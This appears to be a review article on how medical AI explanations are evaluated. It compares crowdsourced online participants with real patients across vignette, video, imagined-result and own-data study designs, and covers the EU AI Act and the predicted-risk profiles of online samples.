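# Crowdsourced participants and real patients in the evaluation of medical AI explanations

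## Medical AI explanations and the people asked to judge them

A medical risk model is a computer program that uses data about a person, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to calculate the probability of a disease or some other outcome, called the person's predicted risk. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways that even their developers cannot trace, so developers often add an explanation, which is text, a chart or an image that gives reasons for the prediction. The field that develops and studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

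Researchers test medical AI explanations by showing them to people, usually clinicians, and asking them questions. When an explanation is meant for patients, researchers often ask crowdsourced participants instead, who are paid to complete online tasks or surveys through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. These participants can read an explanation of heart-attack risk as easily as cardiac patients can, but it is much less certain how similarly the two groups would judge it.

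### Predictions and explanations

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a prototype that warns cardiologists when a patient with chronic heart failure is close to decompensation, a serious worsening of the condition. The model takes seven clinical parameters and returns a percentage, which is a typical model output. In the planned system, 0 to 33% counts as low risk and leads to a recommendation of routine checks. A patient who sees "41%" learns that something may be wrong but not why.

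The most common way to explain a medical AI's prediction is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. A bar chart might show that one patient's kidney values raised the predicted risk by nine percentage points while a normal sodium level lowered it by two. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies and found explanations of this type in 58 of them. The most common method, found in 17 studies, was SHAP (SHapley Additive Explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players.

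A counterfactual explanation gives the changes that would have led to a different prediction. For example, the predicted risk would have been 8% instead of 14% if the patient's systolic blood pressure had been 130 instead of 155. This reads like advice, which makes it appealing but also dangerous, because the model has learned which values are associated with the disease, and lowering one of them does not necessarily lower the patient's real risk. The clinicians whom Haas and colleagues interviewed liked counterfactuals because they point towards action, but Haas and colleagues caution against deriving treatment steps from them without careful constraints.

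Other explanations show what happened to earlier patients with similar data, so the reader can reason by analogy. For scans and other images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, imagines a radiologist who receives a lung scan with an 87% probability of malignancy and a heat map. The patient asks, "why does the computer think it's cancer," and the radiologist cannot answer, because the map shows which regions influenced the algorithm's output but not how the algorithm interpreted them.

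A newer option is to have a language model turn the prediction, sometimes along with the attribution numbers, into a paragraph of ordinary prose. This is probably the easiest form for a patient to read, but it also needs the most checking. Ankolekar warns that explanations which reconstruct a model's reasoning after the fact can sound plausible and still misrepresent it, and a language model writes just as smoothly when its account is wrong.

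People prefer some of these forms to others. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction. Most preferred the SHAP chart for its graphics. They found the third method, Anchors, which gives a short rule sufficient to keep the prediction unchanged, too superficial. No method met all their needs. These participants read laboratory values as part of their jobs, so their ranking is weak evidence of what a heart failure patient without medical training would choose.

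### What the studies measure

Researchers most often collect explanation ratings, which are participants' scores for how understandable, satisfying or trustworthy an explanation is. One standard instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a short questionnaire. Some researchers use only part of it. Haas and colleagues, for example, describe an experiment in which ten clinicians rated explanations on two items adapted from the scale, one for understandability and one for actionability. Ratings are quick to collect and easy to compare, but they measure how well people feel they have understood, and people can be wrong about that.

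Objective comprehension is whether the participant answers questions about the explanation correctly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two tasks that test it. In forward simulation, the participant sees an explanation and a set of inputs and must work out what the model will predict. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the prediction and must work out which change in the inputs would produce a different one. Both tasks have right answers, so researchers can score them. Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a forced choice task, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. This task is closer to a rating because it has no right answer.

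Evaluations can also measure behaviour, or what people do once they have the explanation. For a patient, this could be booking a follow-up test or agreeing to a drug. The clearest example in Haas and colleagues is an experiment they cite, in which radiologists who saw heat maps diagnosed more accurately than those who worked with an unexplained system, but overruled the model less often when it was wrong. A satisfaction questionnaire would have missed the second effect. Similarly, a high trust rating is a good sign only if the prediction deserved trust, since a useful explanation of a bad prediction should make people trust that prediction less.

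### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can also choose how close to real use they want to get. The standard way of dividing up the options comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who distinguish three levels:

- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for clarity, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions. This makes most sense once someone has shown, with people, that the proxy is a good one.
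- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people and a simplified task. Lay participants will do, which gives the researcher a larger pool at lower cost.
- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people and the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is doctors making diagnoses.

Crowdsourced studies of medical explanations belong to the human-grounded level. Patients fit the scheme a little awkwardly, because Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote with domain experts in mind and most patients are lay people. Patients still belong at the application level, because the prediction is about them and they have to decide what to do about it. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that using lay participants avoids paying for highly trained people's time, but a researcher who replaces patients with crowdsourced participants saves mainly on finding and reaching people, and hardly at all on specialists' fees.

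In practice the levels overlap. Haas and colleagues intended to run an application-grounded study, but no clinic was using their prototype yet, so they interviewed experts about a realistic case instead.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features of the real task a simplified task must keep. For explanations written for patients, two obvious candidates are whether the risk shown is the participant's own and how high it is.

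### How crowdsourcing platforms work

A crowdsourcing platform keeps a pool of registered members. A researcher posts a study with a short description, an expected duration and a payment, and eligible members take places until the study is full. Mechanical Turk is a general marketplace for small online jobs, where researchers can restrict a task by country or by how often earlier clients accepted a worker's submissions. Prolific caters to researchers, who can filter its members by their answers to profile questions about age, education, health and many other topics.

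Researchers who need a narrower group can run a short paid screening survey first and invite back only those who qualify. The answers are self-reported, and a member who ticks "diabetes" normally doesn't provide a medical record. Researchers add attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can easily answer, to catch people who click through without reading. They then review the submissions and pay through the platform, which adds a fee. Prolific sets a minimum hourly rate, while Mechanical Turk largely lets researchers decide how much to pay.

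Crowdsourcing is attractive because a study that would take months to fill in a clinic can fill online in a day or two, and larger samples allow more statistical comparisons. The studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer, which is barely enough to compare two versions of a chart. With 600 participants, a researcher can randomly assign people to several versions and also look for differences between older and younger readers.

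Ethics review also tends to be lighter for crowdsourced studies, because an anonymous survey of adults about an invented patient raises fewer concerns than a study that recruits through a hospital and uses medical records. In the United States, federal rules exempt many such surveys from full committee review. Other countries and individual universities have their own rules. Any experiment on people may need approval, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list the time and cost of getting it among the reasons some machine-learning researchers avoid human studies altogether.

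Researchers who recruit crowdsourced participants give up control over who is in the pool, and its members are generally younger and better educated than patients.

### How rarely researchers test patients

The 82-study review gives the best available picture of who takes part in this research. Seventy-five of the studies mainly involved people with formal medical training, including students and residents. Only 8 included people with personal experience of the subject, and only 3 (under 4%) examined how people who had lived with a specific condition dealt with explanations. The categories overlap because one study can test several groups.

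The review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues shows how rare patients are as participants, but it can't show how common crowdsourced participants are, because its rules removed an unknown share of them before the counting began. The review excluded 18 papers because the participants had no relevant knowledge for the task, as when people without medical training judged a breast cancer prediction. It excluded another 19 because they used a simulated model instead of a working one, and this rule may well have removed some online studies with made-up risks. Lay people could still qualify if the application was for them, such as a tool that estimates a healthy person's risk of a disease.

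The figures are also becoming dated. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched the databases on 15 May 2024, and newer reviews have mostly covered other kinds of participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, both from 2026, include only studies of clinicians or other health professionals, so neither could have counted patients.

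### Why patients need explanations at all

Neglecting patients matters even though doctors use the models and talk to patients, because somebody still has to answer questions like the one Ankolekar describes a patient asking in the consulting room. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information, and that extra technical detail can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor.

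The law gives another reason, though a weaker one than people often suppose. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide these explanations. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

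It must also rest on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and this condition shuts out most medical AI. Diagnostic and predictive software usually counts as high-risk by a different route, as a medical device. As van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot (2024), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, point out, Article 86 does not apply to AI medical devices. In healthcare it reaches only a few uses:

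- access to essential benefits and services;
- life and health insurance;
- emergency calls and the dispatch of help;
- emergency triage.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of which systems are on the list. They include a system that ranks patients in an emergency department without diagnosing them and one that decides who is eligible for a mammogram invitation. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is generally not on the list, provided nobody uses the output to prioritise or exclude them. The Act's text doesn't support Ankolekar's reading of it as a legal basis for explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations in general.

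It is also unclear when patients can start using the right in Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. It did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the right already applies. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027, and patients may not be able to use the right before then.

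The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing, including information about the logic involved. Experts dispute whether this amounts to a right to explanation, according to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, and the rule doesn't apply in most clinics because a human makes the final decision.

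When a doctor discusses an ordinary risk score with a patient, informed consent provides a firmer legal basis for an explanation. Every EU member state protects it, and van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot note that it entitles patients to enough information about a treatment to decide whether to go ahead. Neither informed consent nor the AI Act specifies what a good explanation of a prediction looks like. Ankolekar proposes a practical test of whether the patient can say, after the appointment, what the system recommended, how confident it was, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are. This tests objective comprehension, and Ankolekar wants developers to run it with actual patients.

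## Whose risk is explained: invented patients, imagined results and participants' own predictions

Ankolekar proposes a comprehension test in which patients answer questions about their own predictions, whereas crowdsourced participants usually answer questions about someone else's. Researchers can describe an invented patient, let participants watch another person use the system, ask them to imagine that a result is theirs, or run the model on their own data. These four designs differ in who chooses the predicted risks that participants see and in how much those risks matter to them.

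### Invented patients

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates how likely a patient is to have cancer and can help British GPs decide whom to refer to a specialist. Participants read vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented patients.

The vignettes are adapted from an earlier study of GPs. Each describes someone with signs of gastro-oesophageal cancer, which affects the gullet or stomach. One invented patient, Joyce Acorn, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has had indigestion for a month, finds it hard to swallow and has gone off her food. QCancer predicts a risk of 31.9% for her. Below that figure, participants saw an explanation listing the six features that influenced it most, with difficulty swallowing at the top.

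Ten of the vignettes had a low predicted risk and nine had a high one, with the cutoff at 3%, the threshold for referring a patient with suspected cancer in the national guidelines for UK doctors. Each participant read two low-risk and two high-risk vignettes.

Rago and colleagues compared two kinds of feature attribution. Both measure the patient against a baseline, in this case a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex. Occlusion-1 is the simpler method. It changes one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others as they are and recalculates the risk:

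attribution = (risk with all the patient's values) − (risk with this one feature at baseline)

SHAP repeats that subtraction with the other features in many combinations of patient and baseline values and takes a weighted average. This accounts for features that act together, but the resulting number is hard to put into words, unlike an Occlusion-1 value, which is the number of percentage points by which the risk would change if, say, the patient had no indigestion.

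The researchers therefore presented Occlusion-1 both as a chart and as text. They could not see how to write SHAP values as text both faithfully and readably, so they presented SHAP only as a chart. Half the participants compared the SHAP chart with the Occlusion-1 chart, and half compared it with the Occlusion-1 text.

The final sample included 94 Prolific participants, who stood in for patients, and 69 medical students, who stood in for clinicians. After each vignette, they named the most important feature, which served as an attention check. They then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they would trust it. Finally, on a new page, they chose one of four descriptions of what the percentages meant, as a test of objective comprehension.

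The Prolific participants felt they understood the Occlusion-1 text best, at 6.55 on average, compared with 5.62 for the SHAP chart and 5.49 for the Occlusion-1 chart. For them, the simpler Occlusion-1 method had an advantage over SHAP only when it was presented in words. The students' averages were 6.73 for the text, 6.81 for the Occlusion-1 chart and 6.18 for the SHAP chart, but only the difference between the text and SHAP was statistically significant.

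The groups differed over which format they trusted most. Prolific participants gave the Occlusion-1 text their highest trust rating (5.41), ahead of the Occlusion-1 chart (5.06) and the SHAP chart (4.82). The students rated the Occlusion-1 chart highest, at 6.03 against 5.66 for the text. This is weak evidence against using one group to predict another, because the gap in trust between the Occlusion-1 text and chart was not statistically significant in either group, and Rago and colleagues analysed the groups separately, without testing whether they differed from each other.

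The Prolific participants and the students both did badly on objective comprehension, where guessing among four descriptions would be right 25% of the time. The odds that Rago and colleagues report correspond to about 32% correct for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 in the Prolific group, and about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1 among the students. Only the students' score for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing.

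Rago and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too difficult, and the four descriptions are rather abstract. But a note above every explanation had just defined the percentages in nearly the same words as the correct answer. Most participants could also find the longest bar, even if they didn't know what its length meant. In the Prolific group, 72% correctly named the top feature for at least three of their four vignettes, as did 86% of the students. The misunderstanding would not have been clear from the ratings alone, which were mostly a little above the middle of the scale.

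The main advantage of vignettes is that the researcher chooses which risks people see. Healthy 25-year-olds can read about a 32% risk of cancer or a 1% risk without receiving news about their own health. Rago and colleagues didn't make full use of this. They gave everyone both low-risk and high-risk vignettes but published only the average ratings across both, so it is unclear whether people judged the explanation for a high-risk patient such as Joyce Acorn differently from one for a low-risk patient.

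Participants have no personal stake in a prediction about an invented patient. The wording of these vignettes distanced them further from the case. The original readers were GPs, so one sentence begins "Joyce comes to see you about the indigestion", and participants standing in for patients read the case from the doctor's point of view.

Readers also cannot tell how closely the Prolific participants resembled real patients, because Rago and colleagues did not record their demographics. This omission is strange, since the participants were meant to represent patients and their ages would have been easy to collect. The researchers did record the students' ages, which averaged 22.

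### Watching someone else use the system

Participants can watch a system at work on another person instead of reading a vignette, which presents a finished case. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) recruited 750 healthy UK residents, with an average age of 36, through Prolific for *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*. Each watched a three-minute video of a simulated chatbot conversation with a symptom checker, an app that asks people about their symptoms and suggests a cause.

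About half the participants saw a video of a conversation that ended with a diagnosis of migraine. The others saw one that ended with a diagnosis of temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent treatment. Most people considered migraine not very serious, while 90% of those who saw the temporal arteritis video considered that disease moderately or very serious.

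Each diagnosis came with one of three explanations or with none. The first named the symptoms that pointed most strongly to the disease. The second used social proof, telling participants that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis. The third was counterfactual. For example, it told participants that the chatbot would have suggested migraine if the scalp and jaw had not hurt. Participants then answered twelve questions about trust, including how much they believed the explanation and how well they felt they understood it. The researchers did not test whether participants had actually understood it.

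The type of explanation made little difference to trust. Among people who saw the migraine video, trust did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.65). For temporal arteritis the p-value was 0.09, which Woodcock and colleagues call marginally significant. That description is generous, because neither of the two components of trust they identified for this disease, faith and comprehension, differed significantly when they tested each separately.

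The disease mattered more than the type of explanation. Responses differed significantly between the two diseases when participants saw a list of symptoms, social proof or no explanation. With the counterfactual explanation, the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.053). People who saw no explanation, for instance, felt they understood the migraine diagnosis better than the other one, probably because they already knew more about migraine.

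This result does not show that explanations have no effect. Participants in the group without an explanation had watched three minutes of questions about symptoms, followed by a description of the disease, and could work out a good deal from that. With four conditions for each disease, the groups averaged only a little over 90 people, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected. Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

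A video lets the researcher tightly control what participants see of an interactive system. The questions in a real symptom checker vary from person to person, so participants who used one themselves would not have had comparable experiences. The researchers also had ethical reasons for showing healthy people a recording. The script can end with any disease, common or rare, regardless of the viewers' health.

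The explanation for migraine begins "I think this because you have a headache", but the headache belongs to an invented person rather than the viewer. Woodcock and colleagues warn that pain, worry and cognitive impairment may change what people want from an explanation in real life. Even so, 59 of the 195 viewers who left a comment feared that the chatbot had overlooked a more serious disease in the invented person. Someone with the symptoms might feel this fear much more strongly, but the experiment can't show whether that would make a longer explanation more welcome or harder to take in.

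### Imagining that the result is one's own

Researchers can bring participants closer to a patient's position by asking them to imagine that a result is their own. Studies that don't need medical records can also be very large. *Effect of AI Explanations on Human Perceptions of Patient-Facing AI-Powered Healthcare Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which 3,423 Mechanical Turk participants judged radiology reports with the help of an AI system. Explaining individual predictions made the system easier to understand but did not necessarily make people trust it more.

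Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to play a patient who had just had a lung cancer screening scan. They read a report of the results and a transcript of a follow-up conversation. Some received only a radiologist's opinion. Others also received the opinion of an AI system, which agreed with the radiologist, recommended less testing or recommended more. The experiment did not vary the explanation, so it provides little evidence about explanations themselves, but it is a good example of the design.

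Participants agreed less with the radiologist when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI. Their agreement averaged 4.01 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.55 to 4.63 in the other three conditions, and only 48% would have followed the advice, compared with 63% to 65%. It would be hard to run this experiment with real patients, because researchers would have to invent disagreements about their actual scans.

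Madanay's participants came from a survey panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and ethnicity. Their average age was 51, older than a typical crowdsourced sample, but the only requirements were that they be adults and live in the United States. Lung screening there is meant for older people with a long history of heavy smoking, so many of the participants would not have qualified for the scan they were imagining.

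Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) are unusually frank about how much imagination leaves out. For *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, they ran four online surveys in June and July 2020 with a total of 5,520 people in the UK, recruited from a survey panel. They tested ways of telling people their risk of dying from COVID-19 if they caught it, such as percentages, frequencies and visual scales. These formats did not explain an AI prediction, but participants faced the same task of reading a made-up number as though it were about them.

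In the last survey, each of 2,500 participants saw a mock-up with a randomly assigned risk of 0.01%, 0.1%, 2% or 20%. People who saw 20% trusted the information slightly less than people who saw 0.01% or 0.1%, by around a fifth of a standard deviation. Because of the random assignment, these differences can't come from high-risk people being older or sicker, as they might in a clinic. But the mock-ups also showed a margin of uncertainty, which ran from 11% to 23% for the 20% risk and only from 0% to 0.03% for the lowest one, so some participants may have distrusted the wide margin rather than the high risk.

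Imagined results affected how worried people expected to be. Before seeing the mock-up, participants rated how worried they would be about activities such as eating in a restaurant or going to a large cinema. Afterwards they rated the same activities as if they had received the result shown. Average worry on the seven-point scale rose from 4.71 to 5.23 among those who saw a 20% risk and fell from 4.78 to 4.52 among those who saw 0.01%.

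Freeman and colleagues say that asking people to imagine a result removes the emotion of learning something about their own death. It also leaves out their existing beliefs about their own risk, which a real result might contradict. In their first survey, they asked 500 people how likely they were to die if they caught the virus, and estimated each person's actual risk from their age and health. The correlation between the two was only 0.4, which suggests that a real result would have surprised many of these people.

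For ethical reasons, the researchers also stressed throughout that the results were hypothetical. This was surely right, but it worked against the instruction to imagine, because participants had to picture a 20% chance of dying while the researchers kept reminding them that the figure did not describe their own risk.

Even when the results were imagined, people who already considered COVID-19 dangerous saw more risk in them. In the second survey, Freeman and colleagues gave some participants risk figures that clashed with the description of the person at risk. Participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man, so the description affected their ratings more than the number did.

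This is also a concern for vignette studies, because a reader of Joyce Acorn's case has probably formed an opinion of her risk before seeing the prediction and may judge the explanation by how well it fits that opinion.

A small study provides the most direct evidence that people can find it hard to treat invented data as their own. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) interviewed 15 people about an interface for a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. The participants were the researchers' lab-mates, classmates and relatives. Their average age was 28, and most had a background in science or technology. They were not crowdsourced participants, but they were also young and technically confident.

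The interface showed a predicted risk beside the population average and a feature attribution chart of the main "risk drivers". Participants could change the age, weight and smoking status to see the effect on the predicted risk. All the data came from a sample patient, and the researchers asked participants to read the data as if it were their own.

Some participants could not fully imagine that the results were their own. In the interviews, the researchers identified a theme they call "synthetic data detachment", a feeling of disengagement when the data don't reflect the participant's actual health. They don't report how many people felt this way, so we can't tell how common the problem is. The researchers also suspect that participants felt less urgency about understanding the result than they would have about a report from their own clinician.

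Participants' beliefs about diabetes still affected their trust in the system. One participant lowered the weight, saw the predicted risk go up, and trusted the system less. Another lost confidence because smoking had no effect on the prediction. It seems people can be detached from a sample patient and still object when a model's predictions contradict what they think they know about a disease.

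Ngai and colleagues found that most participants understood the interface better than they thought, which is the opposite of what the QCancer ratings suggest. Six of the nine people with usable scores did better than their confidence ratings implied on the questions about the main display, and eight of the nine did on the questions about changing the inputs.

This is weak evidence against the QCancer result. The researchers graded the interview answers themselves, and it isn't clear that a confidence rating of 4 and a grader's score of 4 mean the same thing. Many of the questions were also easier, since saying whether a patient's risk is above or below average takes less understanding than picking out the correct definition of an attribution value.

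### Participants' own predictions

In the last design, participants see an explanation of their own predicted risk rather than an imagined one. They enter their age, weight, smoking habits, symptoms and any other data the model needs. The model predicts each person's risk, and the software builds the explanation from the same data. Participants then answer the usual questions about understanding and trust.

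Giving participants predictions about themselves restores what Freeman and colleagues found missing from imagined results. Participants have a belief about their own health that the prediction can confirm or contradict, and a reason to read the explanation carefully. But their ratings are harder to interpret, because someone who gives an explanation 3 out of 10 may have found it confusing or may dislike what it implies.

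The design suits some models much better than others. QCancer's inputs for gastro-oesophageal cancer are mostly symptoms and habits, which people can report in an online form. The diabetes model that Ngai and colleagues used also takes laboratory results and genetic data, which few people have to hand. To run such a model on crowdsourced participants, a researcher must collect samples, find people who already have their results, or change the model by leaving inputs out. Even simple inputs can be wrong if people misremember their blood pressure or round down their weight.

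The researcher can still assign explanations at random, so comparing a chart with a paragraph remains a fair experiment. However, the researcher no longer controls the predicted risks. If people with high predicted risks rate an explanation lower than people with low ones do, the cause could be the predicted risk itself, or their age, illnesses or past dealings with doctors.

For the same reason, this is the only one of the four designs in which participants' own risks directly determine what the study tests. Each participant reads a prediction of their own risk, so if nobody in the sample has a high predicted risk, the study can't test explanations of high-risk predictions. In the other three designs, a participant's real risk can matter only indirectly, for example because people with a disease know more about it.

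In the last COVID-19 survey, about 630 participants saw a 20% risk of death that the researchers had assigned to them. Very few would have seen a risk close to that if they had received personal estimates. Even with age quotas, which many crowdsourced studies don't use, only 354 of the 2,500 participants were 65 or older, and most of these would have had a risk much lower than 20%. The survey compared five ways of presenting the result, so there would have been only about 70 older people for each.

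In their first survey, Freeman and colleagues estimated people's actual risks, which is half of what this design requires, but they used the estimates only for analysis and did not show them to participants. Calculating a risk from an online form is fairly easy, but showing it to people is much more serious because a high figure can frighten them, a low one can falsely reassure them, and they may be alone at a computer when they see it. Freeman and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing such tools before use on people who receive their real results, with ethical approval and support in place.

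| Design | Range of risk covered | Personal stake | Danger to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patient (Rago and colleagues) | Any risk the researcher writes into a vignette | None, beyond sympathy or general interest | Very low |
| Watching someone else (Woodcock and colleagues) | Any case the researcher scripts | Little, though some viewers worry about the person in the video | Low; a viewer may start to worry about similar symptoms |
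| Imagining the result is one's own (Freeman and colleagues; Ngai and colleagues; Madanay) | Any risk the researcher assigns | Partial; some people feel detached from data that aren't theirs | Low if participants know the result is invented; higher if they mistake it for a real one |
| Participants' own data | Only the risks that occur in the sample | Full | Highest; distress, false reassurance, or a decision based on a wrong prediction |

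## Why most crowdsourced participants have a low predicted risk

An online trial about cancer risk is a good example of how recruitment determines the predicted risks in a sample, because its researchers published figures for almost every step, from the number of eligible people to the risks the model predicted.

In *A randomised controlled trial of the effect of providing online risk information*, Masson, Mills and colleagues (2020) recruited participants through Prolific. Three groups received lifestyle advice and saw their own ten-year risk of developing one of the five most common preventable cancers, shown as a bar chart, a pictograph or a scale from below to above average. A fourth group received only the advice. The predictions came from a fairly simple lifestyle score rather than an AI system, but participants entered their own data and read a result about themselves, as they would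 in a study of AI explanations.

### From the platform to the finished sample

The sample depends first on who joins the platform. Any adult with an internet connection and a suitable device can sign up for Mechanical Turk, but they must also find it worthwhile to do short tasks for small sums. In a comparison of the cost and quality of health survey data from Mechanical Turk and a more traditional survey panel, Herman, Slaughter and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that 25% to 42% of Mechanical Turk workers use it as a main source of income. A retired person with heart failure probably has less reason to join.

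Researchers then decide which members can see the study. The cancer trial was open to UK residents aged 30 to 74 who had never had cancer and had an approval rating of at least 95% from earlier studies. Usher-Smith, Masson and colleagues (2018) report in the trial's protocol that 6,245 Prolific members met these conditions. Excluding people who have had cancer makes sense in a study of the risk of getting it, but it also removes some of the people who know most about being a patient.

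Members take part only if they see the invitation before the study fills up and choose to accept it. The cancer trial paid £3 in total for two sessions, three months apart. It filled up in three days, so people who rarely check their invitations had little chance of taking part. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting more slowly. Herman and colleagues released nine surveys an hour, day and night, for nine weeks, to avoid favouring people who were online at a particular time.

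Some people who accept don't finish. In the cancer trial, 1,163 people consented. Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers excluded 145 for failing an attention check or leaving out data needed for the model. Of the remaining 1,018, 863 completed the last questionnaire. That is a good result for an online study, though a longer or more tiring study might lose more people who are ill.

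The participants' average age was 43 or 44. The trial accepted people up to 74, but 49% of participants were between 30 and 40 and fewer than a quarter were over 50. The sample would probably have been even younger if the researchers had admitted people in their twenties.

### Why average habits can mean a low risk

The cancer model starts with the average ten-year risk for people of the participant's sex and age group. It then adjusts this figure for smoking, weight, diet, alcohol and exercise:

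predicted risk = average risk for that age and sex × relative risk

A relative risk of 1 means that a person's habits make them neither more nor less likely to get cancer than an average person of the same age and sex. The median in the trial was 1, and the middle half of participants had values between 0.8 and 1.2. Their median predicted risk was only 0.83% because most of them were at an age when few people get cancer.

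As an invented example, suppose the average risk is 0.6% at age 35 and 8% at age 65. A 35-year-old with bad habits and a relative risk of 1.5 has a predicted risk of 0.9%. A 65-year-old with good habits and a relative risk of 0.8 has a predicted risk of 6.4%, about seven times as high.

In the trial, a quarter of participants had a predicted risk of 0.53% or less, and a quarter had one of 2.63% or more, which is about five times as high. The same quartiles for relative risk were 0.8 and 1.2, which differ by a factor of only 1.5. Since the model multiplies relative risk by the average risk for the person's age and sex, most of the variation in predicted risk must come from age and sex rather than habits.

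Age has a similar effect in most models that predict common chronic diseases. Heart attacks, strokes, dementia and most cancers become much more common as people get older, partly because damage builds up over decades. Age therefore captures some of the effect of exposures that the model doesn't measure. The predictions also cover a limited period. A 35-year-old smoker may have a high lifetime risk of lung cancer, but most of that risk lies more than ten years ahead.

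Models that use symptoms depend less on age. Joyce Acorn, the invented QCancer patient, has a high predicted risk mainly because she has difficulty swallowing. A young person with the same symptom could also have a raised predicted risk, but a sample of mostly healthy people would include few such people.

Masson and colleagues had to design one of their displays around low risks. A grid of 100 icons can't properly show a risk of 0.83%, so participants in the pictograph group whose risk was 8% or less saw 1,000 icons, with part of the grid magnified. Only those above 8% saw the simpler 100-icon grid. At least three-quarters of the group had a risk of 2.7% or less, so the trial provides very little evidence about how well the display for higher-risk people works.

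Although most participants had a low predicted risk, their median estimate before seeing their result was 25%, and 81% overestimated their risk by more than five percentage points. Nearly a fifth answered 50%, which may have meant they didn't know. Most of those who saw a number found it much lower than they had expected, whereas a patient who feels well and gets a high prediction may find it much higher than expected.

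### A volunteer group with more people at high risk

Researchers can find people with high predicted risks outside a clinic. Our Future Health, a UK health research programme, collects blood samples, physical measurements and health data from adult volunteers. After their appointment, volunteers can use an online calculator from the charity Diabetes UK to estimate their ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes. According to Our Future Health's *How a type 2 diabetes calculator is helping our volunteers* (2025), over 11,000 did so in 2024. A third had a high or very high risk, 40% a medium risk and 27% a low risk.

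Age probably explains part of this. About 60% of Our Future Health's 1.9 million volunteers are 50 or older, compared with 48% of UK adults (Our Future Health, 2025). But the 60% figure covers the whole programme, and the people who used the calculator may have been older or younger than the rest.

The calculator's users were volunteers who chose to find out their risk, not patients whom a doctor had referred. People with a diabetic parent or recent weight gain may have been especially curious, which would make the share at high risk larger than among volunteers in general.

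These results are also hard to compare with the cancer trial, because type 2 diabetes is a different disease and the calculator's designers chose which range of scores to call "high". A fair comparison would run the same calculator on Prolific members and Our Future Health volunteers. Still, the diabetes figures make it doubtful that online volunteers have low predicted risks at every age and for every disease.

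### How crowdsourced participants differ from the public

Herman and colleagues provide the most detailed recent comparison of crowdsourced participants with the public. They gave almost the same health survey to Mechanical Turk workers in 2021 and to members of KnowledgePanel in 2022. KnowledgePanel is a US survey panel that invites people from randomly chosen postal addresses and lends a device to those who need one.

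Even after the researchers removed everyone who claimed to have an invented disease, the remaining 5,775 Mechanical Turk workers were younger and more educated than the US public. Only 8% were 60 or older, compared with 30% of US adults. About two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the public.

Younger people tend to have fewer chronic illnesses. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, 22.5% of a Mechanical Turk sample with an average age of 36 reported a chronic illness. In a separate online sample of people aged 50 and over, 39.2% did.

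Much of this difference seems to come from age rather than from unusually good health. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* (Walters, Christakis and Wright, 2018) discusses an earlier study in which Yank and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk workers with a national sample. Yank and colleagues found few significant differences in diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol within age groups. This fits the cancer trial, in which participants' risks were about average for their age.

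Mental health shows the opposite pattern. Walters and colleagues surveyed 984 Mechanical Turk workers in 2016 and found that they were more than twice as likely as a national sample to screen positive for depression, after adjusting for sex, race, education, income and employment. The difference also varied by age. Workers under 50 were two to three times as likely as their peers to screen positive, while workers aged 50 and over were less likely.

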